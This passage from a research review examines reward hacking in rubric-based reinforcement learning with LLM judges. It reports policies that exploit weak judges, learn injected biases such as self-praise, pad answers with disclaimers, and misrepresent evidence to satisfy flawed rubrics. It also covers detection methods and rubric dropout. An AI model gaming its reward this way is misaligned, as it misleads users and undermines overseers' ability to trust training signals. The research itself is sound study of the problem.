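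GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, labeled the reward model's training data and picked the winners. The researchers used one model throughout to keep disagreement between models from confusing the results, but this means the win rates measure quality as judged by GPT-4.1. The HealthBench gain is better evidence because physicians wrote those criteria, but the best rubrics drew on responses from 16 strong models, so some of the gain may come from distillation. The study supports the claim that better rubrics delay over-optimization, but it doesn't compare rubric rewards with those from an LLM judge that has no rubric.

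### Credit that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues measured exploitation more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the policy's responses to 300 test prompts. The panel used the same criteria and formula as the training judge, so any difference between their scores comes from how they applied the rubric.

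The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge credited at one checkpoint but not at the previous one. Their exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums cover every criterion for every test prompt. $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the bicarbonate response gets new credit for the safe dose (weight 1.0) and for explaining the partial correction (0.7), and the panel rejects only the explanation. The rate is then 0.7/1.7, or 41%.

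| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. Larger policies had the same problem. In medicine, the rate for 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter policies also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

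The rate can rise even if the policy exploits no more errors. If 100 new credits include 61 real improvements and 39 mistakes, and the real improvements later shrink to 21 while the mistakes stay at 39, the rate goes from 39% to 65%. However, the paper reports that the number of mistaken credits also grew, and HealthBench shows some real loss. With the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain, falling to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450.

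The mistakes were mostly failures to read closely. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of the 53,447 mistaken credits. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion required both the 150 mEq dose of bicarbonate and the reason for it, the judge might give full credit for the dose alone. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response never stated, and in the remaining 29%, it accepted a related but different claim. These mistakes weaken the reply that a rubric can supply the knowledge a judge lacks, because that reply depends on the judge being able to check a response against a written criterion.

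The results for the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, are harder to interpret because the panel may not be more accurate than it is. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges' decisions with experts' labels on about 3,200 response-criterion pairs in each subject. GPT-OSS-120B had macro-F1 scores of 80.2 and 80.1, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. So when the panel rejects a new credit from GPT-OSS-120B, the panel may be wrong.

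The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the policy would have been to write them without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $o$ is a response, $x$ the prompt and $C$ the rubric, and the log-probabilities are averages per token. $\Delta$ moves toward zero as the policy learns to respond without the rubric as it would with it. In all four runs, the correlation between $\Delta$ and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97, and their peaks were within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's own reward kept rising almost to the end of training, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

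### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence on benchmarks outside the training data. They used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and every 20 steps they scored the policy's responses with both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, Sonnet's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, Sonnet's score for the science policy fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then, its responses were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one ran to the length limit.

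The divergence between the GPT-4o-mini and Sonnet scores is better evidence of exploitation than the size of the gap between them. If GPT-4o-mini scored responses higher than Sonnet by a fixed amount, the two scores would still move together. The divergence isn't conclusive, because Sonnet's errors could change as the policy's style changes.

Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by dropping a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The reward then uses only the criteria that remain:

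$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is the judge's verdict on criterion $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion is kept and 0 if it is dropped. The remaining criteria are the same for all responses in a group, so GRPO can still compare them. A policy that opens every answer with a summary to satisfy "well organized" gets no reward from that criterion on steps that drop it.

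The table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Training | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% of criteria dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% of criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

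Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. It barely changed the peak scores in medicine, and even the best version lost about 12 points from its peak in science. Dropout also depends on removing duplicates, because if two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, at least one remains 75% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

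Nearly every setting was run only once, so the gains of one or two points in medicine could be chance. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, and both dropout settings also helped the smaller policies there. The method gives rubrics a practical advantage over a Likert score because it samples from a list of criteria, which a Likert score doesn't have. A developer could vary a Likert judge's instructions instead, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that.

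### A bias added on purpose

With an ordinary judge, it is hard to tell which error a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias to the reward:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

$J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the ordinary rubric score. A second judge sets $b$ to 1 if the response has a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a particular format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each of these biases on an instruction-following dataset and a health dataset. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 in the main experiments.

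The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It took longest to exploit self-praise, which early in training was less common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones. Ordinary training doesn't encourage a feature like that, so the policy presumably encounters the reward for it less often.

On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and the policy trained without an added bias scored 47.4. The policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1. The other two policies that exploited a bias on the health data scored 43.2 and 44.4, slightly above the untrained model. A policy can therefore exploit its judge and still improve slightly on a benchmark. However, an AI agent that read the responses and total rewards in the training logs, without knowing the bias, located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average.

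This experiment shows that a policy can learn to exploit a consistent bias within a few hundred steps, even when most of its reward comes from a rubric. It provides little evidence about whether rubrics protect against bias, because the code adds the bonus after the judge has applied the rubric. Adding the same bonus to a Likert score would probably have much the same effect.

### When the rubric leaves something out

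Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse responses if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical policy trained under the strong judge. Their panel of three models compared its responses with those of the original model on 500 prompts. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. The panel produced a clear winner both with and without the rubric on 432 prompts. On 304 of those, it preferred the trained policy when it used the rubric and the original model when it didn't.

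The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, indicate what changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The proposed cause is that rubrics mostly reward a response for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items. Items that reward inclusion carried 90.2% of the weight, while items about correctness or leaving out unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised the satisfaction rate for inclusion items from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the rate for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

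The bicarbonate rubric has the same weakness. Even its pitfall item is phrased positively, so it rewards a response for mentioning the danger of overcorrection. A response could meet all seven items, add a false statement about another drug, and still get full marks. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should contain, but they can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might add.

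The evidence for this cause is correlational. When the policy satisfied more inclusion items on a given prompt, its responses tended to be longer ($r=0.53$) and to contain more incorrect claims ($r=0.20$). The proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed ($r=-0.01$), so much of the increase in errors may come from making more claims. The researchers didn't retrain the policy with more weight on avoiding errors, which would test the explanation directly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides some support for it, since adding one criterion about answering the question and staying within its scope improved the policy's appropriateness.

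The comparison without the rubric also has limits. The judges in it still had instructions to rate five qualities and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response, so in effect they used a general rubric that targeted the suspected fault. The conflict was much milder on HealthBench prompts. There, the judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 57% of the prompts with a clear winner, and its overall rating was only 0.24 points higher. Only models judged the responses, and each setting had only one training run.

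A rubric can also contain a criterion that is wrong. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *ImpossibleRubrics* without training a policy. They collected questions that demand a definite answer the supplied documents can't support. Eleven models wrote rubrics from the questions and documents, and another model then wrote a response to each rubric, aiming for a high score. The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if this response misrepresented the evidence but scored at least as high as an honest one.

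This happened on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric. In one task, the documents contained no trials of whether ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the question required a probability. One rubric gave credit for answering 0.0%, apparently treating missing evidence as evidence of no effect. A response with that answer scored 100, while the honest response scored 36. The rubric writer had the relevant documents, so access to outside information didn't prevent the false criterion.

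The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on the model used to check whether a response misrepresents the evidence. Qin and colleagues applied three versions of that check to the same 45 rubrics and responses and got exploitation rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%.

### What the skeptic predicts

If the reward is just the judge's opinion, as skeptics argue, the most direct prediction is that the policy will learn whatever the judge gets wrong. The weak-judge runs fit this well. Replacing the weak judge with a strong one removed most of the measured exploitation while the rubrics stayed the same, so the rubrics alone didn't make the reward reliable. A defender can answer that a rubric with a strong judge held up on HealthBench for the whole run. But these measurements detect only errors that another model can recognize, so they would miss the misconceptions that all the models share,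 which worry skeptics most.

Gaps in the rubric, however, don't depend on what does the checking. A set of program tests can also omit a requirement, and a policy trained with RLVR could then ignore that requirement. So a policy that exploits an incomplete rubric isn't evidence that rubric rewards are just judge opinions.

The comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues counts against the identity claim. If a rubric reward were just the judge's overall opinion in structured form, the same models should usually reach the same verdict with and without the rubric. The two verdicts agreed on only 28% of the prompts with a clear winner. Without the rubric, the models marked responses down for padding and errors, which the rubric score could barely reflect. The rubric therefore changed the reward substantially, and for the worse by the models' own overall judgment. This result is still compatible with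 the source claim, because models wrote these rubrics and nothing outside the models checked them for omissions.

### The missing comparison

None of these five projects trains a policy on an LLM judge's Likert score, without a rubric, until quality declines. They therefore show that rubric rewards can fail, but not whether they fail less than Likert rewards would. A policy might exploit a Likert judge sooner, because a confident tone can raise the overall score even when the response meets no specific requirement. Or it might take longer, because a judge giving an overall score can penalize padding that no rubric criterion mentions.

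For most of the training runs that did use a Likert judge, we have only one final score per reward, so we can't tell when either policy began to get worse. The closest evidence is again in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where a single overall score did less damage than a sum of separate verdicts, but both judges had the same checklist.
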